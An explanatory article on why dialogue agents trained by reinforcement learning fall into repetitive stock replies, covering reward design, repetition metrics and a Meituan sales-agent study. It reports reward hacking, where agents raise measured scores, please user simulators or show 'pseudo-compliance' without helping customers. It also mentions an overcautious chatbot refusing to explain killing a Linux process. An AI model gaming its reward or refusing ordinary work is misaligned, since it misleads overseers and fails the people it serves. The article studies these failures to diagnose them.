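# Repetitive and rigid "safe" replies in dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning

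## What are rigid "safe" replies, and how are dialogue agents trained?

A dialogue agent is a language model that holds a conversation of several turns, often with a goal such as a sale or a donation. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Agents trained this way can settle on a few bland replies that rarely get low scores, and use them whatever the user says.

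In an invented example of this pattern, an agent makes a sales call to the owner of a small noodle shop, offering a place on a food-delivery platform. The owner objects that the commission is too high. The agent replies, "I completely understand your concern, and I'm happy to help with anything you need." The owner then explains that the shop's only cook could not keep up with more lunchtime orders, and the agent repeats the same sentence. Finally, the owner says that a rival platform took two months to pay out and doubts that this one will be quicker. The agent repeats the sentence again, and the owner hangs up.

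Each reply, read alone, breaks no rule. It is polite, promises nothing false and offends nobody, so an auditor who saw only one of the three would pass it. But a sentence that fits all three objections answers none of them. The owner learns nothing about the commission, the lunchtime rush or the payout dates, and the agent makes no use of what the owner has just revealed about the shop. Checking replies one at a time misses this fault, which only shows when a reply is read with what came before it.

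### Three meanings of "safe"

People who build these agents call such replies "safe", and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to run together.

In training, a safe reply is one that is unlikely to draw a penalty. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, a study of a sales agent done largely at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They describe one variant of their agent as "safe" but rigid and another as "safe" but repetitive.

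In business, "safe" usually means compliant with company rules or the law. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates prices for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. The agent must follow a set procedure of several stages and may not over-promise or invent facts. The Meituan study scores compliance as 100 minus penalty points for prohibited terms and false promises.

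In the debate about chatbots, "safe" often means harmless in content. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that took this too far. When a user asked how to kill a Linux process (the ordinary way to stop a running program), one model refused to help harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model, as well as to the training method. These refusals have since become less prominent.

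The sentence in the noodle-shop call is safe in all three senses, so the differences between them are hard to see there. Other replies are safe in some senses but not others. A false claim to offer the lowest price in town is harmless in the chatbot sense but breaks a compliance rule. A reply copied word for word from the company's approved script breaks no compliance rule, but in Yang and colleagues' set-up close copying counts towards a training penalty. A false promise is safe in the training sense if the scoring includes no check for false promises.

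Rigidity, a failure to adapt to what the user says, is also different from repetition. A program can count repeated wording, but a person or another model has to judge rigidity. Suppose the agent had answered the second objection with "That's a fair point, and I'm glad you raised it", and the third with "Thanks for being so open with me." These replies share almost no words, but neither helps the owner. Replies can also be repetitive without being rigid, since an owner who asks for the commission rate twice should get the same figure both times.

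Repetition can also go unnoticed by a customer who gets only one call. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that "Okay" is a harmless way to start one reply, but not most replies.

### The training steps in order

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The starting model in the Meituan study learned from 31,000 anonymised sales dialogues. Fine-tuning produces a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far. If the human salespeople in the examples often said "I completely understand your concern", the policy will give that sentence a high probability even before training uses any reward.

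Reinforcement learning then repeats a loop many times. The policy samples replies, drawing them at random according to their probabilities. For the complaint about the commission, it might draw two copies of the stock sentence, one clear account of what the commission pays for, and one rash promise to halve it. Sampling already favours replies the policy is likely to give, because training cannot directly reinforce a reply that is never drawn and scored.

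Next comes the scoring. Say the stock sentence gets 0.6 each time, the clear account 1.0 and the rash promise -2.0.

Training does not use these scores raw. It converts each one into an advantage, which is how much better the reply scored than expected. Algorithms differ mainly in where the expectation comes from, as Lambert explains. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional model to predict the score, while GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of replies to the same message and compares each with the group's average. In the simple form that Baldo and colleagues use, the advantage of reply $i$ in a group of $G$ replies is

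$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

The four scores above average 0.05, so the clear account has an advantage of 0.95, the rash promise -2.05, and each copy of the stock sentence 0.55. The stock sentence's advantage is positive because the rash promise pulls the average down. If a second clear account replaced the rash promise, the average would rise to 0.8 and each copy of the stock sentence would have an advantage of -0.2.

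The update then changes the model's parameters so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative advantage become less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can shift the probability of a reply. The loop then repeats with the updated policy, which in the example now produces the stock sentence a little more often.

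One more term holds the process back. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. According to Lambert, most training on human feedback still used such a penalty as of 2026, though many projects that train models to reason have dropped it.

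The KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It is largest for replies that the starting model rarely gave, and small for a stock sentence that the starting model already gave often. If the starting model gave the sentence half of all the probability and the trained policy gives it everything, the sum in the formula is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ is about 0.035. This is very small compared with rewards on the scale of 0.6 or 1.0. When a policy ends up giving only a few of the replies that would have been acceptable, this is usually called mode collapse. A KL penalty of ordinary size slows mode collapse but does not rule it out.

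### Where the scores come from

A turn-level reward scores each reply separately. In the Meituan study, this score depends mostly on length, following a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1.0 for a reply of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reply that fails checks for repetition and copied script gets -2.0 instead. The noodle-shop sentence is slightly shorter than 30 tokens, so it would get a middling score whenever it passed the checks.

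The agent receives a session-level reward once, when the conversation ends. Yang and colleagues add a bonus for a sale and subtract points for rule violations. The noodle-shop call had no sale and no violations, so it scores zero, which is still higher than the score for a call with a false promise and no sale. The session-level score measures what the company wants, but a single number for the whole call can't show which of the three replies lost the owner.

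Some qualities are hard to write down as rules, so developers train a reward model to score replies for them, using human preferences. People see two replies to the same message and choose one. The reward model learns scores $r$ such that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Someone who sees only the first exchange of the noodle-shop call may well prefer the sympathetic sentence to a bare commission rate, and a reward model trained on such choices could keep rewarding sympathy at the second and third objections. Zeng and colleagues combine a reward model with a second language model that acts as a judge and with fixed rules for things like numbers and formatting.

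Training on whole conversations also requires a conversation partner, and practising on real customers is risky and slow, so developers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Yang and colleagues give theirs a persona for each conversation, such as "price-sensitive" or "skeptical", and the noodle-shop owner could be one of these. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, trained a persuasion agent without a simulator, using rewards for single sentences that covered repetition, inconsistency and relevance. *UserRL*, a training framework described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), combines simulated users with turn-level and whole-conversation rewards, and starts from supervised fine-tuning to keep the policy from collapsing early.

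How well a simulator stands in for a person matters a good deal. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of likeness to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. A simulated shop owner might therefore accept the stock sentence and move on to the next topic, giving the policy no sign that anything had gone wrong. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a related risk, that the agent learns to win the simulator's approval instead of succeeding at the task.

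That is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to compression. Developers want many things from a reply, but the score is a single number, so very different replies can receive the same score. In the noodle-shop call, a length score rates three copies of one sentence as highly as three apt answers of the same length. If the copies are easier to produce, nothing in that score pushes the policy towards the answers.

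### Why a modest reply can beat a better one

Even a score that does favour the better reply can lead to the stock sentence, because training of this kind maximises the average reward. Take a policy that has two options whenever an owner objects. The stock sentence scores 0.6 every time. A varied, concrete answer scores 1.0 in four cases out of five, but in the fifth it trips some rule and scores -2.0. (The 1.0 and the -2.0 are the best and worst turn-level scores in the Meituan study; the 0.6 and the one-in-five rate are made up.) The concrete answer then averages

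$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times (-2.0) = 0.4,$$

which is less than 0.6, although it is the better reply four times out of five. To break even, it would have to draw the penalty in no more than about 13% of cases.

Even a gap of 0.2 in average reward can lead a policy to use one reply almost exclusively. Lambert shows that the best possible policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the stock sentence over the alternative by $e^4$, or about 55. A policy that started out using the two options equally often would end up using the stock sentence about 98% of the time. Real training runs stop well before this limit, and Yang and colleagues also rescale their advantages, so this figure is not a forecast for their agent.

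This arithmetic holds only if the policy cannot distinguish the risky fifth case from the other four. If it could, it would give the concrete answer in those four and the stock sentence in the fifth, for an average of 0.92. The stock sentence is therefore the best reply in all five cases only when the policy cannot predict the penalty, either because the rule is noisy or because the policy has not yet learned what triggers it.

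*IB-RL* (2026), another study of sales agents, uses a scoring table that sets how each kind of reply changes the state of a simulated customer. Empty transitional talk changes nothing. A direct, concrete answer adds 0.05 to the customer's trust, while vague pricing, a false "lowest price" or an exaggerated guarantee subtracts 0.15. If each reply triggered only one of these entries, an agent whose attempted answers drew the penalty more than a quarter of the time would, on average, keep more trust by saying nothing of substance. But admitting uncertainty and offering to check also adds 0.05, so an agent unsure of its commission rate has a low-risk way to address the owner's question.

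## How is repetition measured within a turn and between turns?

Intra-turn repetition is repetition within a single reply, such as "I understand, I understand your concern, I understand." Inter-turn repetition is the reuse of the agent's own earlier replies in the same conversation, as in the noodle-shop call. An agent can have a high rate of one and a low rate of the other. Among the general-purpose models that Yang and colleagues tested for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 had an intra-turn rate of 35.19% and an inter-turn rate of 1.01%, while Longcat-Flash-Chat had 3.02% and 23.13%.

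### Counting inside a reply

Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For a single reply, a simple measure of repetition is

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The stuttering reply above has eight words and therefore seven bigrams (two-word runs). Three of the seven are "I understand", so there are only five different bigrams, and $\text{rep}_2 = 1 - 5/7$, or about 0.29. With trigrams (three-word runs), the same reply scores zero because none occurs twice. A published repetition rate means little without $n$.

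The fraction in this formula is a well-known measure called distinct-n. Li, Galley and colleagues proposed it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) for chatbots that answered "I don't know" to almost anything. They counted the different words or bigrams in all of a model's replies to a test set, then divided by the total number of words in those replies. Later papers, such as *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), usually divide by the total number of n-grams, which makes little difference. Their baseline model, trained on film subtitles, had a distinct-1 of 0.0056, or fewer than six different words for every thousand it produced.

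Distinct-n measures different things depending on which replies are pooled. The stock sentence from the noodle-shop call, "I completely understand your concern, and I'm happy to help with anything you need", has 14 different words and no repeats, counting "I'm" as one word. Alone, it has a perfect distinct-1 of 1.0. Pooling the three copies from the call gives 14 different words out of 42, or 0.33.

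Distinct-n also depends on length. A longer text has to reuse words like "the" and "you", so its score falls even if the writing is no more repetitive. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) criticises this bias against models that write longer sentences and proposes a version adjusted for expected diversity, which agreed better with human ratings in its tests. The bias is a problem for comparing trained agents, because a reward for replies of about 30 tokens would change distinct-n through length alone.

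Zhou and colleagues instead measure repetition in simulated users by the share of conversations in which any trigram occurs more than five times. The noodle-shop agent isn't repetitive by that threshold, because each of its trigrams occurs only three times.

### Overlap with earlier replies

To measure inter-turn repetition, a program can check how much of a new reply the agent has already used. If $G_n(a_t)$ is the set of n-grams in the reply at turn $t$, and $E_n$ is the set of n-grams in the agent's earlier replies, then

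$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{|G_n(a_t) \cap E_n|}{|G_n(a_t)|}.$$

Shi and colleagues, who trained an agent to ask for charity donations, used the Jaccard ratio instead. It divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of different words in the two together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

They compared each candidate reply with each sentence in the conversation so far, and treated a ratio of 0.5 or more as repetition.

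The repeated sentence in the noodle-shop call has a ratio of 1 with itself, which is not much of a test. Suppose instead that the agent's second reply had been slightly different: "I understand your concern, and I'm here to help with whatever you need." This version has 13 different words. It shares 11 of them with the original (I, understand, your, concern, and, I'm, to, help, with, you, need). The original has three words of its own (completely, happy, anything) and the new version has two (here, whatever), so

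$$J = \frac{11}{11 + 3 + 2} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 0.69.$$

That is well above the cut-off, and the program correctly marks the reply as a repetition.

Suppose the second reply had been "Your worry makes perfect sense to me. Whatever would be useful, just ask." It expresses the same sympathy and then makes the same open offer of help. But taken as a whole, it shares only "your" and "to" with the original, out of 25 different words, so the ratio is 0.08 and the reply passes easily.

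The Jaccard ratio can also be low despite exact copying when the two sentences differ in length. If the agent follows the stock sentence with "I'm happy to help", all four words repeat earlier ones, and the overlap measure gives 1.0 for single words. The Jaccard ratio is only 4/14, or 0.29, because the longer sentence has ten other words.

Shi and colleagues accepted these gaps because their starting model tended to repeat common sentences from its training data, usually word for word. They also tried comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), but found the Jaccard ratio simplest and most effective. The ratio can still miss repetition, as in a conversation they print from the baseline model. The agent asks, "Would you be interested in donating today?" The user declines, and some turns later the agent asks, "How much would you like to donate to the charity now?"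 The two questions share two of their 15 distinct words, a ratio of 0.13. The user gave the conversation one point out of five for avoiding repetition, though it also contained many word-for-word repeats.

A penalty on shared words rewards a paraphrase as much as a new answer. When Li and colleagues added a technique for choosing varied wording, it produced more variety in words but none in meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", and performance did not improve. According to *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, which cites earlier experiments by Tevet and Berant, people are better at telling apart texts that differ in variety of meaning than texts that differ in variety of wording.

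### Repetition that helps the user

A program that penalizes every repeated sentence will also penalize some good replies. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks again how to donate, and the agent is right to repeat its answer.

They therefore added a second check for replies that reach the 0.5 cut-off. If the reply is a question, the program checks whether the user has already answered it. Asking again after an answer counts as "real" repetition, while repeating a question that the user ignored counts as "fake" repetition and is not penalized. If the reply is a statement, the agent may repeat it when the user has just asked for that information. Otherwise, the program counts it as real repetition. After this check, 9.0% of the final model's candidate replies still counted as repetition.

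In the noodle-shop call, an agent that got no answer to "How many lunch orders can your kitchen handle?" could ask again until the owner explained about the only cook.

The check depends on how accurately the program tracks the conversation. Shi and colleagues' system recorded just five facts, such as whether the user wanted to donate. It filled in the record using classifiers that labelled what each speaker was doing. These classifiers were unreliable, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.66 for the agent's turns and 0.62 for the user's. The check can also mistake new information for repetition when the sentence pattern is the same. "The commission on delivery orders is 18%" and "The commission on pickup orders is 6%" have a Jaccard ratio of 5/9, or 0.56. If the agent offered the second fact without being asked, the program would count it as a repetition.

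### What the sales study measured

In the Meituan study, Yang and colleagues score repetition during training, as part of the turn-level reward, and again when they evaluate the finished agents. The reward's repetition score is based on repeated tokens within the reply and word overlap with the previous three turns. They give a cut-off of 0.4 and a formula for the rule that applies it, but no formula for the score itself, so it is unclear what size of n-gram they used or how they combined the two parts. The overlap check would miss a sentence repeated after more than three turns.

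As printed, the rule passes a reply if its repetition score is at most 0.4 *or* its similarity to the closest line of the company's sales script is at most 0.85, so only a reply that fails both tests receives the penalty of -2.0. An agent could therefore repeat one sentence for a whole call without penalty, provided the sentence is not too close to the script. The accompanying text describes a penalty for violating the criteria, so the "or" may be a mistake.

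Yang and colleagues give no formulas for their evaluation metrics. They say that a language model judged the conversations, but not whether it also produced the repetition rates or whether a program counted them. An inter-turn repetition rate of 10% could mean that one reply in ten repeated an earlier one, or that a tenth of the words did. The rates can still be used to rank agents within the study, but they can't be compared with Shi and colleagues' 9.0%.

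Readers also have to infer the meaning of the study's other measures mostly from their names. "Prefix-R" appears to be the rate of repeated openings, and "Filler" the rate of padding. The identity detection rate is presumably how often the agent is recognized as a machine, since Yang and colleagues link a high rate to "robotic responses". The positive attitude transfer rate seems to be how often the customer's attitude improves during the call.

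These last two measures are the closest the study comes to measuring rigidity, and they are the basis for its conclusion that an agent that hardly repeated itself was still rigid. Both are indirect. An agent could answer every objection and still sound like a machine because its grammar is too polished, and a customer's attitude can improve just because the price is good.

### Repeated moves

Another approach tracks what each reply does and ignores its wording. The scoring table in *IB-RL* penalizes an agent that repeats the same push for three or more turns with no new information. The simulated customer's trust stays the same, but two other scores fall by 0.04 and 0.05. The agent would avoid this penalty by adding a new fact, but not by paraphrasing the push.

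Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, turned this idea into a general measure for emotional-support conversations. They use a list of ten tactics, including validation ("Your feelings are valid"), advice, questioning and offers of assistance. The "stickiness" of a tactic $T$ is the probability that it appears in a turn, given that it appeared in the supporter's previous turn:

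$$\text{stickiness}(T) = P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1}).$$

This measure would catch the paraphrase that the Jaccard ratio missed. "Your worry makes perfect sense to me" is validation and "just ask" is an offer of assistance, and the stock sentence also contains both.

To label the tactics automatically, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,518 sentences labelled by a trained annotator. The resulting taggers had an average F1 score of 0.80, with the highest score for questions (0.94) and the lowest (0.59) for reappraisal, which means trying to change how someone sees their situation. Zhan and colleagues then compared consecutive turns by human supporters with those by three models from 2023, which are now several generations old.

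| Supporter | Pairs of turns | Bigram overlap | BERTScore | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.266 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.556 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.502 |

The models reused a tactic in the next turn about half the time, and the humans about a quarter of the time. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, showed almost no difference between the two, perhaps partly because raw BERTScores tend to be high for any two fluent English texts.

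In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the pattern "invisible to standard similarity metrics", which is too strong because bigram overlap was four to five times higher for the models than for the humans, a larger ratio than for stickiness. Bigram overlap can't show which moves the models were repeating, but the taggers' labels can. The models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns, and advice was also among the tactics they repeated most.

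Some of the gap in stickiness probably comes from the length of the replies. A supporter who picks two of the ten tactics at random each turn will repeat any given one 20% of the time, and a supporter who picks five will repeat it 50% of the time. The human supporters averaged about 21 words and two tactics per turn. In a later part of the study, small Qwen3 models with a simple prompt averaged at least 70 words and about four and a half tactics. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues also plotted how often each tactic appeared when it had not been in the previous turn. Whether a tactic had been in the previous turn made little difference to how often humans used it, but it made a large difference for the models.

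Repeating a tactic is not always a fault. In one of the human conversations that Zhan and colleagues print, the supporter asks questions five turns in a row, including how long the other person has felt this way, what about the new job makes them feel that way, and whether they still enjoy any part of it. Questioning has the highest possible stickiness there, but every question is new and most follow from the previous answer. Conversely, an agent that alternated between sympathy and advice regardless of what the user said would have a stickiness of zero, because the measure only compares neighbouring turns.

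### One opening for every customer

The comparisons so far are made within one conversation, so they miss repetition across conversations. An agent that opens a thousand sales calls with "Hi, I'm calling with a great opportunity for your business" can still have an inter-turn repetition of zero if it never uses the sentence twice in the same call.

Detecting this kind of repetition requires pooling replies from different conversations. The thousand openings contain 10,000 words but only ten different ones, so their pooled distinct-1 is 0.001. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* distinguishes between sampling one reply from each of many conversations and sampling several replies to the same message. A model that uses the same varied set of replies for every message can do well on the second and badly on the first. For this reason, *Measuring and Improving Semantic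 Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) proposes Sem-Ent, which assesses variety of meaning across all the messages in a test set.

Yang and colleagues do not specify whether the Meituan study's "Prefix-R" covers repeated openings across calls or only within each call. Their training rewards do not penalize the agent for reusing an opening across calls, because the repetition check covers only the previous three turns and the session-level reward applies to one call at a time.

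### Varied replies that ignore the customer

Even variety measured across pooled replies can mislead. An agent could have four sympathetic stock sentences and pick one at random whenever an owner objects. Its replies would vary within and between calls, but they would not depend on what the objection was.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe this failure in agents that write out their reasoning before acting, and call it "template collapse". They separate two things that ordinary measures of variety mix together. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the text that the model produces. Then

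$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z)$, the entropy of the output, measures its overall variety. It is 2 bits with four equally likely replies and 4 bits with sixteen. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the input is fixed. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, is how much can be learned about the input from the output.

If owners raise four different objections equally often, four invented sales agents fall into the four categories that Wang and colleagues describe:

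| How the agent replies | Entropy for a fixed objection (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Category in RAGEN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock sentence for everything | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |
| Four stock sentences, picked at random | 2 | 0 | Template collapse |
| One apt answer to each objection | 0 | 2 | Compressed reasoning |
| Four wordings of each apt answer | 2 | 2 | Diverse reasoning |

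The two agents in the middle rows each use four replies equally often, so both have an overall entropy of 2 bits, and distinct-n over a large set of calls could easily be the same for both. But only one of them answers the owner. A developer who tracked entropy for a fixed input, as is common in reinforcement learning, would prefer the agent that doesn't.

Mutual information between long texts is too hard to calculate exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the reasoning given each input in a batch, then guess the input that gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, random guessing would be right 1.56% of the time, and this method would do no better on a model in complete template collapse. For the agent with four random stock sentences, the guess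 would be right a quarter of the time, which is also chance.

In their training runs, this retrieval accuracy fell before the agent's success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure based on mutual information had a moderate correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between -0.11 and -0.14. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles and maths problems. The calculation isn't specific to reasoning, so it could also be applied to customer-facing replies, but how well it would work there is unknown.

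In fact, the idea has a history in dialogue. Li and colleagues used mutual information in 2015 to choose between replies. For a message $S$ and a possible reply $T$, the basic version of their score was

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T).$$

The first term is high for replies that are likely after the given message, and the second lowers the score of replies that are likely after any message. The baseline model ranked "I don't know" above "Twenty-five" as a reply to "How old are you?" The second term penalizes "I don't know" because the model gives it a high probability after almost any message.

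High mutual information shows that a reply depends on the input, but not that it helps. Suppose the noodle-shop agent replied "I completely understand your concern about the commission", then "about the kitchen", then "about the payout dates". Anyone could match each reply to its objection, so retrieval accuracy would be perfect, but the owner would learn nothing. Catching this requires checking whether the reply answers the question. In *IB-RL*, for instance, the simulated customer's trust rises after a concrete answer and falls by 0.04 after a reply that gives no answer and only pushes for contact details.

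## What happened when a sales agent was trained one turn at a time?

In the Meituan study, Yang and colleagues trained one version of their sales agent on single replies instead of whole conversations. This version had an inter-turn repetition rate of 41.75%, against 2.71% for the full version, and made fewer sales to simulated customers. In the study, which they presented in July 2026 in the industry track of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, they argue that the single-reply version looked compliant only because it kept giving safe, repetitive replies. They call this "pseudo-compliance". The gap in repetition is large, but it is less clear that training on single replies caused it, or that this version was especially compliant.

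### Data, rewards and rival methods

All the trained agents started from the same model, which had already learned from the 31,000 sales dialogues. An in-house model, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 samples from live use, played the customer. The agents then trained for at most 70 steps.

Each reply earned a turn-level reward:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(\ell - 30)^2}{2w^2}\right) & \text{if the reply passes the checks} \\ -2.0 & \text{if it fails them} \end{cases}$$

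Here $\ell$ is the length of the reply in tokens, and $w$ sets how quickly the score drops as the length moves away from the ideal of 30. Yang and colleagues give no value for $w$, but if it were 10, a 20-token reply would get 0.61. The checks are the ones for repetition and copied script, which are hard to fail because of the "or". Yang and colleagues also mention a reward for style and tone, but the formula has no term for it. The turn-level reward doesn't depend on what the customer said, so a 30-token reply on an unrelated topic could get full marks.

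At the end of the call comes the session-level reward:

$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha \cdot \text{sale} - \beta \cdot \text{violations}$$

"Sale" is 1 if a language model classifies the customer as intending to buy, and 0 otherwise. "Violations" is the sum of the penalty points. The paper does not give the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ either.

The reward arrives only at the end of the call, so training has to assign credit for it to individual replies. At each turn, part of the model predicts the final reward, and a reply's session-level advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 when the noodle-shop owner raises the second objection, and the call ends in a sale worth 1. The reply to that objection gets an advantage of 0.8, whether or not it helped. Over many calls, luck should average out, so that useful replies have higher advantages on average.

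The full method, which Yang and colleagues call DuCA (Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment), puts the two kinds of advantage on the same scale before adding them:

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + \frac{A_{\text{session}} - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each kind of advantage within a batch. Suppose session-level advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and turn-level ones 0.5. If training added the two first and rescaled the sum, a turn-level difference of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.05, and the outcome of the sale would dominate the sum. With separate rescaling, the same difference becomes 1.

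Yang and colleagues compare DuCA with three other training methods. REINFORCE++ adds all the rewards together. GRPO also adds them, but rescales the sum within a group of samples. GDPO rescales each reward separately within the group before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) introduced this change because samples with different mixes of rewards can have the same sum. Yang and colleagues also compare DuCA with the fine-tuned starting model and two general-purpose models with no sales training.

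### What the agents did

The table combines the main results with those for the single-turn variant.

| Agent | Conversion (%) | Compliance | Turns per call | Intra-turn repetition (%) | Inter-turn repetition (%) | Repeated openings (%) | Padding (%) | Identity detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.85 | 65.13 | 9.85 | 35.19 | 1.01 | 7.69 | 59.82 | 2.50 |
| Longcat-Flash-Chat | 19.99 | 70.17 | 9.27 | 3.02 | 23.13 | 39.10 | 33.35 | 5.92 |
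| Fine-tuned starting model | 22.23 | 59.11 | 11.41 | 9.37 | 35.87 | 52.30 | 51.70 | 10.59 |
| REINFORCE++ | 21.51 | 61.32 | 11.18 | 8.34 | 30.17 | 50.34 | 54.69 | 9.99 |
| GRPO | 22.88 | 65.40 | 12.49 | 5.48 | 15.29 | 47.76 | 61.19 | 9.28 |
| GDPO | 22.51 | 68.53 | 12.19 | 6.48 | 17.22 | 50.03 | 55.96 | 8.41 |
| DuCA | 24.44 | 66.72 | 9.91 | 4.20 | 2.71 | 34.44 | 49.21 | 6.11 |
| DuCA, single-turn variant | 21.64 | 60.09 | 12.02 | 8.94 | 41.75 | 57.41 | 45.71 | 10.34 |

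The reported 6.82% gain in conversion over GRPO is relative. The actual rate rose from 22.88% to 24.44%, or about 16 more sales per thousand calls. Repetition changed much more. Before reinforcement learning, the model reused its earlier replies at a rate of 35.87%, and GRPO, GDPO and DuCA all reduced that rate substantially. So in this study, reinforcement learning mostly reduced repetition that was already present.

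Low repetition alone didn't lead to more sales. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest repetition rate between turns, though it often repeated itself within a reply, and its conversion rate was within 0.03 points of GRPO's. GDPO scored higher than DuCA on compliance. The positive attitude transfer rate, which the table leaves out, barely differed between agents, ranging from 42.7% to 44.7%.

### Why scoring single replies could favour a stock sentence

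For the single-turn variant, Yang and colleagues replaced the practice calls with "single-turn interaction scenarios" and rewarded each reply with a weighted sum of its compliance and conversion scores. They don't explain how they scored a single reply for conversion. Presumably a judge rates whether it moves the customer towards buying.

They report that the variant's compliance rose faster during training than that of the other versions. They attribute this to "safe" but repetitive behaviour, citing the 41.75% as evidence. They also say that without a multi-turn loop, the agent can't learn how its replies change what the customer wants.

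The noodle-shop call shows how this could happen. The owner could raise a fourth objection, that the shop might be unable to cancel after a month. The stock sentence would still score 0.6 every time, and a concrete answer would still average 0.4.

In single-turn training, these four objections are separate exercises. The stock sentence wins each one by 0.6 to 0.4, and the score for the fourth reply doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in the first three. If the agent uses the winning replies in a single call, the owner hears the same sentence four times.

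There are two quite different ways to reverse that ranking. One is to check each reply against the agent's earlier ones and give every repeat a score of -2.0. The other is to leave the reply scores alone and add a bonus for a sale at the end. Suppose the bonus is worth 5, and the owner buys in 30% of calls with concrete answers but only 5% of calls with the stock sentence. The average totals for the call are then:

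| What the scoring covers | Stock sentence, four times | Four concrete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply alone | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Each reply, with a check for repeats | -5.4 | 1.6 |
| Each reply alone, plus the sale bonus | 2.65 | 3.1 |

Checking for repeats doesn't strictly require training on whole calls. The agent's input includes the conversation so far, so a program can compare a single new reply with the earlier turns.

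But if the exercises come from recorded calls by human salespeople, the sentence the agent uses most will often be missing from the earlier turns. The agent could then use it in every exercise without failing the check, and only start repeating itself once it had to continue its own calls. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe this mismatch between recorded conversations and an assistant's own for assistants trained on recorded chats. They add that a single-turn reward doesn't encourage moves that help later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question.

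A developer can also score one reply by what follows it. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) continues the simulated conversation for a few turns after a reply and scores the reply by its effect on the user's state. Looking two turns ahead worked best. Fewer turns could miss delayed effects, and more turns added noise from later replies. In the noodle-shop call, two turns would be enough for the owner's irritation to lower the stock sentence's score.

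### The starting model already repeated itself

Yang and colleagues describe the single-turn variant's inter-turn repetition as "surging to 41.75%". It was 35.87% before training, so single-turn training added about six points. The other 33 points of the gap between the variant and DuCA, the full method, exist because DuCA reduced repetition below its starting level.

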